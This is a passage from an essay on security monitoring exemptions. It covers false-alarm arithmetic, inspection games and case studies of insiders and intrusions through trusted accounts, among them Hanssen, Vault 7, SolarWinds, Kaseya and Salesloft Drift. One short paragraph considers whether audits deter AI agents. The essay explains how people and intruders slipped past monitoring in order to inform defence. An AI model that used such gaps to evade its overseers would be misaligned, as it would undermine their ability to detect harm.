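| 5% of events, with reviewers blind to one kind of harm in five | 4% | 32% | 74% |
| 5% of accounts, read in full | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Exempt account | 0% | 0% | 0% |

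A predictable sample can be even worse. The EPA's calendar covers about 17% of days, but anyone who reads it knows which days. Someone may also remove trusted accounts from the pool before drawing the sample, and s is then zero for those accounts, however many events the organisation reviews in total.

### False alarms

Exemptions remain tempting because harmful events are so rare that most alerts are false. Suppose a company records a million events a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 80% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces eight true alerts and about a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about ten full-time analysts to find those eight events.

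When harmful events are rare enough, most of a detector's alerts are false even if it flags only one harmless event in a thousand. Many people would expect most of the alerts to be real. They are committing the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare harmful events are. If b is the share of events that are harmful, d is the share of harmful events the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless events it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), which is small when b is much smaller than f.

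In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real on a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more intrusions. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

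Axelsson expected operators to learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. The evidence came from places such as power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also assumed the intrusion rate. But real workloads can be just as bad. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened patient records about 1.8 million times each working day, setting off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy staff could investigate.

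An exemption looks attractive in these conditions. Suppose the company's vulnerability scanner produces 1,000 of the million daily events, the 0.1% share used earlier, and 600 of the thousand false alarms. Exempting the scanner removes about 60% of the analysts' work and raises the share of alerts that are real from 0.8% to 2%. On most days the exemption hides nothing harmful, because none of the ten harmful events involves the scanner. The analysts see the benefit every day but may not notice when someone misuses the scanner's account.

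*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alert is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting times. Another option is to investigate only some alerts and choose them well.

### Inspection games

If auditors start with the most serious kinds of alert and never get to the less serious ones, the less serious violations are in effect exempt. Yan and colleagues argue that insiders can adapt to this by weighing what they would gain from each kind of violation against the chance that someone will investigate it.

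Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) defines an inspection game as one between an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee with an incentive to break the rules. If the inspector always checks, the inspectee obeys and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector never checks, the inspectee breaks the rules. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random, with probabilities that depend on what each has to gain or lose.

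*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) accounts for inspectors who check and still miss the violation. Suppose the inspector checks with probability p and succeeds with probability d, and the penalty is b times the gain from an undetected violation. Breaking the rules has no expected gain once pd reaches 1 / (1 + b). If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of discovery is enough, so an inspector who succeeds 80% of the time has to check 12.5% of the time. At the 5% sampling rate used earlier, the same inspector would need a penalty of 24 times the gain. For an exempt account p is zero, so no penalty is large enough to remove the expected gain.

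Von Stengel's own version lasts for several periods, and the inspectee can see when the inspector has used an inspection. Suppose an auditor can review one night out of two, and the penalty for theft equals the gain. If the auditor always reviews the same night, a thief can steal on the other. The auditor does best to review the first night with probability one third, and even then the thief can expect to gain a third of what an unwatched theft would bring. When people can see that the audit budget has run out, they are all in effect exempt until the next budget period begins.

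The inspector does better by committing to a random plan and announcing it. In von Stengel's analysis, the inspectee then obeys for as long as any inspections remain. Blocki and colleagues use this kind of commitment for hospital audits, and they count harsh punishment as a drawback because frightened staff may work less well. In Yan and colleagues' method, the auditor investigates types of alert in a randomly chosen order and limits the time spent on each type. They tested the method on six weeks of Vanderbilt's logs and a set of 1,000 credit applications, and it did better than simpler rules against the attackers in their model.

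These models assume someone who weighs the gain against the punishment, which fairly describes many thieves but not a careless employee or a faulty script. It is also unclear what would count as a punishment for an AI agent. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that prospect may not affect what the model does during a task. Random checks would still catch some of the harm such an agent does, but an organisation should not rely on them to deter the agent.

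## Human insiders in positions of reduced oversight

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years, told investigators that he would never have done it if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Inspection models assume that people weigh the risk of detection in this way. Peter Williams, an executive who for years stole software from his employer, a maker of hacking tools for governments, fits these models less well. He kept dealing with a Russian buyer of the software even after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft.

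### Advice drawn from past cases

Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders probably committed the remaining thefts too, because those involved bulk material that nobody noticed was missing. The inference is reasonable, but a site with poor stock records might also miss a theft by an outsider.

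At a later *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), a speaker explained that the guide's title reflects its focus on the mistakes that made good practices necessary, which best-practice guides rarely describe. The speaker also contrasted diamond mines and casinos, which expect their staff to steal, with high-security organisations whose staff have a strong sense of loyalty. A casino is unlikely to stop filming a dealer because of the dealer's good character, but an intelligence agency may be tempted to stop monitoring an employee for that reason.

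The first edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended that organisations separate duties, enforce least privilege, and log and audit what employees do online. It also recommended extra caution with system administrators and other privileged users. Under this advice, people with more access receive more scrutiny, whereas exempting an organisation's most trusted people from monitoring does the opposite.

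### An agency that trusted everyone

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, first approached Soviet military intelligence in November 1979, and spied during three periods until his arrest in February 2001. He gave Moscow thousands of pages of classified documents, including American strategies for nuclear war, and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. Aldrich Ames, a spy inside the CIA, had betrayed two of the executed sources four months before Hanssen did, so Hanssen was not solely responsible for the deaths. The fullest public account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), which estimates that his second period of spying alone did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage to intelligence programmes.

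In his last years as a spy, Hanssen got most of his material from the FBI's computerised case files. He ran thousands of searches for things he had no reason to know, and he also searched for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could log searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating.

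The unread log was not a monitoring exemption, because the FBI treated all its employees this way and had no stricter internal standard from which to exempt anyone. Its security programme relied on employees staying loyal. Other intelligence agencies required regular polygraph (lie-detector) tests and financial disclosures and checked how staff used their computers, so the FBI's whole workforce could be described as exempt by comparison. Hanssen was also poorly vetted, with one background reinvestigation in 25 years, and the FBI did not resolve the warning signs it turned up.

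Hanssen benefited from two exemptions. The first began in 1995, when the FBI lent him to the State Department for a job that took a few hours a day. For six years, nobody at either agency supervised him or wrote him a performance evaluation. No one seems to have decided that he deserved this freedom. His superiors had wanted a harmless post for a man who had failed as a manager, and then they largely forgot about him.

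The second exemption covered everyone at the FBI. After American intelligence lost nearly all its important Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986, the FBI and CIA eventually set up a joint team to find the cause. In 1993 the team listed 40 CIA employees who had had access to the lost operations, but it made no comparable list for the FBI. The FBI then spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It had information suggesting that the spy might be one of its own employees, but in this search it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of them until late 2000.

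Poor document controls were another reason. Because of them, an earlier FBI task force had been unable to establish who in the bureau had known about two of the lost sources. Saltzer and Schroeder's second argument for least privilege, that it leaves fewer suspects to examine, is especially relevant here because the FBI, without a list of people who had access, had nowhere to start looking among its own staff.

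The FBI learned of some of Hanssen's misconduct, but he faced no consequences. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself, claiming he had done it to demonstrate a security flaw. Nobody questioned this explanation. Later, FBI technicians found password-cracking software on his machine, and he told the security manager that he had needed it to connect a colour printer. It is unclear whether a clerk could have got away with the same excuse, since the FBI was reluctant to take any security violation seriously.

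Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) reported a commission's finding that year that Hanssen did not appear to have hacked into any FBI files or to have had administrator access. The Inspector General's later account contradicts the finding about hacking, but the most damaging spy in the FBI's history apparently did not need administrator access.

### A network with looser rules

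In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA had not known that anything was missing. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material in the spring of 2016 from a network where the agency developed such tools.

Estimates of the data taken from the CIA network range from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The CIA could not narrow the range because the network lacked user activity monitoring, which records what each person does on a system. The agency required such monitoring on its main office network but not on "mission systems" like this one.

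This was a monitoring exemption based on environment. The CIA had set looser rules for the development network than for the office network, because of mission needs and speed, and the development network complied with all of them. The owners of mission systems could decide how, or whether, to police themselves. The exemption extended to personnel checks. Frequent security reviews covered privileged users of the office network, but not privileged users of mission systems or people with extraordinary access, such as the developers of the tools.

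The network also had ordinary security failures. Users shared administrators' passwords, controls on removable storage did not work, and most of the sensitive tools were not kept apart from one another. The folder holding the finished versions of the tools was better protected, and the CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This suggests that the extra protection worked, but the folder was several terabytes, which would have made it harder to take anyway.

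The CIA task force wrote its report for the agency's own leaders, so it had little reason to soften its criticism for the public. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted version after it became evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### Suspicious acts that look like the job

Edward Snowden was a contract systems administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. His disclosures of classified documents became public in June 2013. An official quoted in NPR's *Officials: Edward Snowden's Leaks Were Masked by Job Duties* (2013) said that people had seen Snowden moving documents, "but it was his job". His supervisors did not realise that he was also making digital copies.

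If the official is right, someone saw Snowden move the documents and accepted it because of his role, much as an analyst might close an alert because of its source. It would have been useful to compare the documents he moved with the ones his task required. However, the remark comes from one anonymous official a few months after the disclosures, when the agency had an interest in making the theft look almost impossible to notice.

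The Hawaii site probably also had a gap in monitoring coverage. TIME's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site* reports that officials told Reuters the NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software there because the site lacked the bandwidth to install it and make sure it worked. Other government sites had begun installing such software well before Snowden arrived, according to iTnews' *NSA's anti-leak upgrade hobbled by bandwidth issue*. The Hawaii site therefore had less protection than others because of its network connection, not because the agency trusted its staff more. It is unclear how well the software would have worked against an administrator with a legitimate reason to move files.

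The number of documents Snowden took is uncertain. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates it at 1.5 million. Snowden disputed many points in the committee's report, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) noted that much of the report's explanation of how he took the material remains secret. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much a working monitor would have recorded.

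### Insiders who join the investigation

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment, with administrative access to the company's cloud servers. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he downloaded gigabytes of its confidential data. He also tampered with logs and tried to make colleagues look responsible, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

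By January 2021, Sharp was working on the team responding to the breach. While on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $1.9 million from the company. When it refused, he published some of the files. FBI agents searched his home in March, about three months after the theft. He then planted news stories in which he posed as a whistleblower and blamed an unknown intruder. The company's share price fell by about 20%, wiping out more than $4 billion in market value. Because that drop followed the false stories, it is a poor measure of what the theft itself cost. The court ordered Sharp to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

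Prosecutors did not describe any monitoring exemption. The company knew about the breach within weeks but took longer to identify who was behind it. The main weakness was a lack of separation of duties, because Sharp could change how the company kept the logs that recorded his own actions. Putting him on the response team made this worse, but it was an easy mistake to make, because the people who know a system well enough to repair it are often those who had the access to steal from it.

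Williams had much more control over the investigation into his thefts. He worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight components of those tools, which he sold to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). As a "super user" he could see all activity, logs and data on the network, according to court records cited by the security news site Zetter Zero Day in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

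In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that same month and supervised the investigator assigned to the leak. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an offline-only device to the internet, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). Williams also told one of the company's developers on a video call that the developer was under suspicion and suspended. Trenchant seized the developer's devices and later fired him. The developer denies taking anything, and prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct.

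Williams sold another tool in June 2025, eight months after the company had learned of the leak. The FBI had been running its own investigation that he did not oversee. In August, agents confronted him with the evidence and he confessed.

Williams's plea agreement put the company's loss at $35 million, but that figure matches an estimate he had given the FBI for just two of the tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of $1.3 million in restitution already agreed, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The public record therefore supports a loss of many millions but not a precise amount.

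Williams was effectively exempt from the inquiry because he was supervising it as Trenchant's general manager. An investigator could suspend a developer and examine his devices, but would have needed unusual courage to do the same to Williams. An executive can become exempt in this way without anyone deciding that he is above suspicion. The court records do not show that Trenchant monitored Williams's account less than other accounts.

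### Exemptions and other failures

Withdrawing an exemption would have helped in only some of these cases. The table separates the exemptions from failures of vetting, access control or coverage.

| Case | Monitoring exemption | Other failures | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, FBI | No supervision at the State Department; search for the spy passed over FBI staff | Nobody's searches reviewed without an allegation; weak vetting and document controls | 21 years |
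| Vault 7, CIA | Development network free of the monitoring required on the office network | Shared passwords; poor control of removable storage | About a year |
| Snowden, NSA | Moving documents accepted as part of his job, by one official's account | Anti-leak software not yet installed | Start of copying unclear; public in June 2013 |
| Sharp, Ubiquiti | None reported | Administrator could tamper with logs of his own actions | Weeks for the breach, about three months to the search of his home |
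| Williams, Trenchant | Supervised the inquiry into his own thefts | One person could reach all the tools and logs | 30 months for the leak, 40 months to his confession |

The CIA would probably have gained most from ending its exemption, because it already used the monitoring that the exempt system lacked on other systems. Its investigators thought this monitoring could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. At Trenchant, an independent inquiry might have stopped the sale in June 2025 but not the thefts of the previous 30 months. Looking at its own staff would have been a start for the FBI, but without records of who had read what, it might still have struggled to find Hanssen before he began using the computerised case files.

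### Positive deterrence

Most security measures deter people by making discovery or punishment more likely. Positive deterrence tries to make them less inclined to do harm by treating them fairly, supporting them when they are under strain and giving them reasons to care about the organisation. On this view, heavy surveillance can backfire because employees who feel distrusted may become resentful and less loyal. This concern may not apply to AI agents, which may have nothing like human resentment.

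*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research and stresses social science rather than purely technological approaches. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* includes a section on finding the right balance.

Surveillance that sours relations at work could also weaken detection by making staff less willing to report colleagues. Employees' tips exposed many of the frauds ACFE studied, so an organisation may lose more than it gains from a monitor that discourages them. Tips also help only if someone acts on them. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, himself an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Inspector General believed the supervisor had heard enough to follow it up. He didn't, and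 the FBI had no procedure that required him to. Hanssen continued spying, with interruptions, for another decade.

Hanssen's history offers little support for positive deterrence. The Inspector General thought the personality and background he brought to the FBI probably mattered more to his first decision to spy than anything that happened to him there, so better treatment might not have stopped him. The risk of discovery seems to have influenced him more. He said he broke off contact in December 1991 out of guilt, but the investigators were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew of a new effort to find spies. But he was not always cautious. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had spied for the KGB.

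Williams's case supports the idea better. He told the court that he had suffered from anxiety, depression and burnout, and his wife wrote that he had refused her suggestions to step back from work. A company that had noticed the strain might have reduced his responsibilities. However, he and his wife were writing to win him a shorter sentence. Prosecutors pointed out that he earned more than $2.25 million during the years of the thefts and attributed the crimes to a taste for luxury.

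The strongest argument against intrusive measures may be the harm they do to innocent staff. After Ames's arrest in 1994, some FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. That worry was sound because if very few employees are spies, most of those who fail the test will be innocent. Axelsson made the same argument about intrusion alarms. But some useful measures are much less intrusive. Hanssen said that a meaningful financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him most. The Inspector General recommended annual disclosure for staff with access to sensitive information, with additional checks for those with unusually broad access.

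Leaving trusted people unmonitored also harms innocent people. The FBI pursued a CIA officer for what Hanssen had done, Sharp tried to implicate his colleagues, and a developer at Trenchant lost his job while his manager kept stealing. In each case, a reliable record of the trusted person's activity could have protected someone else. So positive deterrence is a good reason to monitor with restraint and explain the monitoring to staff, but not to exempt senior people. Employees may well resent monitoring more if their managers are exempt.

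### The missing cases

In four of these five cases, the organisation learned of its loss from something other than its own monitoring. The FBI received information identifying Hanssen, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's tools, Snowden's documents appeared in public, and Trenchant's code turned up with a foreign broker. An insider who steals quietly and passes the material to someone discreet may never be discovered. The CIA admitted that it might still have been unaware of the theft if the thief had given its tools to a hostile state instead of publishing them.

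Researchers can count only the insiders somebody discovered. According to the Software Engineering Institute, the practices in its early guides came from 150 known cases between 1996 and 2002, and *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fifth Edition* (Collins, Theis and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 1,000. A larger collection gives a better picture of how known insiders behave, but it still leaves out the insiders nobody discovered.

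This selection can distort the evidence in either direction. Suppose 20 insiders steal through monitored accounts and 20 through exempt ones, and the organisation discovers 16 of the first group and 4 of the second. A count of known cases would make theft through exempt accounts look a quarter as common as theft through monitored ones, when the two were equally common. But the thefts through exempt accounts that are discovered have probably gone on for longer and done more damage, so they are more likely to lead to a public inquiry. Famous cases may therefore exaggerate how often exemptions are to blame.

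The cases also lack a comparison group. Hanssen was awkward, broke security rules and worked without supervision, but nobody knows how many loyal FBI agents had the same record. The CIA said that most of the data on its mission systems had as little protection as the stolen tools. The agency lacked the records to tell whether, or how often, other data was stolen from those systems, so the exemption could have been more or less dangerous than Vault 7 makes it look.

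Zou used satellite readings to make such a comparison for air pollution. An organisation could attempt something similar by randomly sampling exempt and ordinary accounts with comparable access, recording both groups equally for a few months, and having the same reviewers examine the records without knowing which group they came from. Serious misuse is so rare that a single organisation might find none in either group, but it could still compare lesser violations, such as people opening files they had no reason to read.

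## Service accounts and trusted software

Relatives and colleagues can report a human insider, but an organisation depends mostly on logs and alerts to detect misuse of a service account, which only software is meant to use. Astrix Security, which sells protection for such accounts, says attackers target them because they usually have too much access and too little monitoring. Four large intrusions between 2020 and 2025 suggest this is partly right, although some of the affected organisations had good records or even noticed something odd.

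### Why service accounts get less attention

According to ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense*, companies built many of their defences for people who log in from known places. If an employee signs in from abroad at three in the morning, an analyst has a reason to investigate. Time and location are less useful for spotting misuse of service accounts, because the retailer's backup account always works at night and a cloud service may run one program from several countries. Service accounts also repeat the same bulk operations all day. An analyst who has investigated many alerts about them and found nothing wrong will be tempted to switch the alerts off.

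Analysts also find it harder to tell whether an alert about a service account matters. They can phone a sales clerk to ask about unusual activity, but with a service account they first have to find out who runs the program, and the developer who set it up may have left. Managers may underestimate this problem. CIO Influence reports that in a survey by ManageEngine, which sells identity-management software, 80% of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or ownerless machine accounts, but barely half of the practitioners confirmed it.

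Service account passwords are also harder to protect and replace than those of human users. A person can change a password in a minute and confirm a login on a phone, but a program can't do the phone check, and copies of its password may sit in several scripts and configuration files. If an administrator changes the password and misses one copy, whatever depends on that copy stops working. The old password therefore often stays in place, and a thief can keep using it. How hard it is to replace passwords depends partly on preparation. After an intruder misused one of its integrations in 2025, the internet company Cloudflare (2025) issued new secrets for all the outside services connected to its customer records and began replacing them every week.

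Security teams make these exemptions because they fear breaking production, the systems a business depends on from day to day. An analyst who wrongly suspends a clerk's account interrupts one person's work for a morning, but wrongly suspending the account that runs an online shop may close the shop. Software suppliers raise similar concerns. Commvault's *Antivirus Exclusions for Windows*, a guide for users of its backup software, says customers must exclude certain files and folders from antivirus scans, or backups may fail. An older version also warned that these exclusions might make the computers more vulnerable to attack.

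Like the need for speed, the fear of an outage is a weak reason to leave an account's activity unrecorded or unread.

### Behaviour-based detection

A behaviour-based detector learns what an account usually does and raises an alert when the account does something else. Service accounts ought to suit this method, because most of them have a narrow task and a regular schedule. The detector has to tolerate a lot of variation in an employee's account, because the employee's work changes from project to project, but it can be strict with an account that runs a nightly backup.

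Because service accounts behave regularly, they should also set off fewer false alarms, and Axelsson showed that a low false alarm rate is the main condition for useful alerts. If each of 1,000 service accounts sets off one false alarm a year, analysts receive about three a day, compared with more than 140 a day if each sets off one a week.

Microsoft offers several alerts of this type for applications that read email. One goes off when an application suddenly reads far more mail than before, and another when a similar jump occurs within a few days of someone changing the application's credentials. These alerts can work even if nobody has seen the intruder before.

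In practice, an account's normal behaviour may be much less predictable. If several programs share an account, the detector learns their combined behaviour, which may include almost anything. A new version of a program may contact new servers or read new tables, so analysts get used to odd alerts after an update. Some harmful actions also look much like the account's normal task. If the backup account reads every customer record a second time, only the time and destination of the copy differ, and the detector can't use the destination unless somebody logs it. An intruder who knows the software well can also imitate its ordinary traffic.

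### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, and that the government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders hid their own code in Orion updates, which carried SolarWinds' digital signature. According to GAO, nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, though the intruders spied on far fewer of them.

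FireEye, the security company that exposed the campaign, reported in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that the intruders had designed the hidden code's traffic to resemble messages that Orion normally sent to its maker. Customers also had an ordinary reason to accept the updates, because the valid signatures correctly showed that the software came from its supplier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that attacks through suppliers can get past controls that organisations have tuned to trust well-known programs. Customers therefore probably examined Orion less closely because they trusted it, although it is unclear how many had deliberately relaxed their monitoring of it.

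Trust seems to have weakened the response too. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes reporting by Wired that in late May 2020 the US Department of Justice noticed one of its servers, which was running a trial version of Orion, communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department asked Mandiant to investigate and also brought in Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a vulnerability in their code but couldn't find one. In July, with the cause still unknown, the investigators and the company stopped communicating. A month later the department bought Orion. FireEye did not detect the intrusion in its own network until November.

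The department did better than most victims because it recorded the traffic, noticed it and called in experts. But it was apparently reassured about the product when the engineers found no flaw. They were looking for a mistake in their own code, but the intruders had added code to it. The connection was still unexplained, which was reason to keep watching the server closely. This account relies on Wired's unnamed sources, who inferred from the purchase that the department was satisfied.

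Palo Alto Networks also came close to the truth. In October 2020 its security software blocked a malicious program on the company's own Orion server. Staff isolated the server, investigated, and told SolarWinds. "We thought this was an isolated incident," Unit 42 wrote later. After this report, SolarWinds had heard from at least two customers about suspicious activity on Orion servers, and it was much better placed than any one customer to connect the reports.

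The blocking is encouraging because the software checked the new program's behaviour, so arriving on a trusted server did not protect it. Palo Alto Networks sells this software and benefits from telling this story, but a check on actions can still work when the organisation has trusted the wrong actor.

GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. A federal official quoted by SC Media said the intruders had been in agencies' networks for months before anyone detected them, so some agencies may no longer have had the relevant logs. This looks like a general coverage gap, because nothing suggests that agencies kept Orion's logs for less time than other logs.

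### Kaseya

The attack on Kaseya's customers involved a much clearer monitoring exemption. Kaseya sells VSA, which IT firms use to manage their clients' computers remotely through a program installed on each one. On 2 July 2021, criminals used unknown flaws in VSA to send out ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details* reports that fewer than 60 customers were directly affected, but many of those ran IT for other companies, and the attack reached up to 1,500 businesses in all.

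Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021), a security company's analysis, reports that Kaseya had required customers to exclude VSA's program folder and working folder from antivirus scans. Antivirus software therefore ignored what VSA's program did, and the ransomware arrived through that program. Fortinet (2021), another security company, reported that Kaseya also recommended excluding the working folder from security alerts to prevent false positives. Every customer that followed these instructions examined VSA less closely because it was trusted. A company may be able to keep its own exemptions secret, but a supplier has to tell thousands of customers what to exclude, so criminals can read the list too.

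It is unclear how much the exclusions mattered. Sophos says only that they may have let the criminals install the program that carried the ransomware. The criminals also tried to turn off parts of Microsoft's antivirus, so scanning the folder might not have saved every victim. Several antivirus products did detect the ransomware itself. Sophos says its own anti-ransomware feature blocks encryption anywhere on a protected drive, including in excluded folders. This is again a vendor's claim about its own product, but a customer who excludes a folder because scanning interferes with VSA has no obvious need to turn off a check for mass encryption as well.

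Customers noticed the attack the same day because ransomware is obvious to its victims. The exemption therefore can't have given the criminals months of undetected access, the way a lack of oversight did for Hanssen. But it could still have done serious harm by delaying detection even briefly, because ransomware does so much damage in its first hours.

In May 2026, almost five years later, Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps* still told customers to exclude eight folders, including the working folder, and to trust about 30 programs. SolarWinds asks for less. The January 2025 revision of its *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018) says exclusions are not necessary and that organisations should assess files before excluding them. However, if antivirus software blocks some of Orion's files, SolarWinds suggests turning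 off active scanning during installation, a short exemption that covers the period when new code arrives.

Suppliers can also test whether an old exclusion is still needed. Microsoft now tells customers to remove several exclusions for its Exchange email server because they may hide backdoors. It first checked that removing them did not harm performance or stability on an up-to-date server running Microsoft's antivirus. A supplier can do this testing once for all its customers, whereas a single customer would struggle to justify it.

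### Midnight Blizzard

An old test account left Microsoft's corporate network exposed, though nobody seems to have chosen to leave this weak point. Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds campaign, guessed the account's password. The account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The group used it to take control of an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and eventually read staff email, including that of some senior leaders. According to a TechTarget news report, *Microsoft*, the group had used the account since November 2023. Microsoft detected the attack six to ten weeks later, on 12 January 2024.

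Microsoft identified the attack in its logs of email activity, using what it already knew about the group, and says it responded immediately. Lists of known hostile internet addresses would not have been enough, because the group's addresses changed too often.

The earlier failure involved access controls and perhaps monitoring. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test environment today, mandatory policies would ensure it had the second login check and the company's "active protections". This implies that the old environment lacked some of these, probably because it predated the policies. Microsoft doesn't say whether the missing protections included monitoring, so there may have been no monitoring exemption. But an organisation that applies new monitoring rules only to new systems exempts the old ones, usually without recording a decision to do so.

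The word "test" can also lead people to underestimate an application's risk. Light monitoring may be reasonable for a test application that can touch only invented data, but this one could be used to reach real mailboxes. Microsoft advises customers to review the privileges of every identity, especially those that are unknown or no longer in use. An unused application is also the easiest kind to monitor, because anything it does is unusual.

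### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. To access these accounts, Drift held tokens, strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reported that an intruder stole the tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. As far as is known, the chat agent itself did not misbehave.

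Cloudflare published an unusually detailed account of its losses. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, eleven days after the first login. The stolen text included 104 access tokens that Cloudflare had issued to customers. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

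The intruder deleted the job that had exported the data, but enough logs survived for Cloudflare to reconstruct the theft. Monitoring was therefore weaker at examining activity than at recording it. A behaviour-based detector might have caught the export, because it is very unusual for a chat tool to export a company's entire support history. Cloudflare now advises organisations to set alerts for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places.

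Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture, and both Drift and Salesforce ran outside its network. It doesn't say that it had monitored Drift less closely than its employees, so this could be a simple coverage gap. It would instead be an exemption if Cloudflare had an alert for large exports by its staff and had excluded integrations from it.

An alert on the export would also have come too late to stop a three-minute theft, unless it automatically blocked the export. An alert on the first unfamiliar login would have given Cloudflare more than four days' warning before the main theft. Cloudflare also recommends limiting what each integration can reach and which internet addresses it can connect from. These limits work even without monitoring.

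Customers also had to know every system Drift could access. Google at first believed the theft involved only Salesforce. On 28 August it reported that the intruder had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A company that had reviewed only its Salesforce logs would have missed the email access.

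### How many machine identities there are

A machine identity, or non-human identity, is roughly any account or credential that software uses to identify itself. Several organisations, most of which sell products for managing these identities, published surveys about them in 2026. Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,930 cybersecurity leaders for its *2026 Identity Security Landscape*. Help Net Security reported ManageEngine's results in *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*. Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders, as the trade magazine Security Management reported in May. SANS, which mainly trains security staff, also ran a survey, which ITPro covered in *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*.

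| Survey | Business of the organisation | What it counts | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Sells security and identity products | Machine identities, including AI agents | 109 per human identity |
| ManageEngine | Sells identity-management software | Service accounts, keys, bots, agents and certificates | Over 100 per human at nearly half of organisations |
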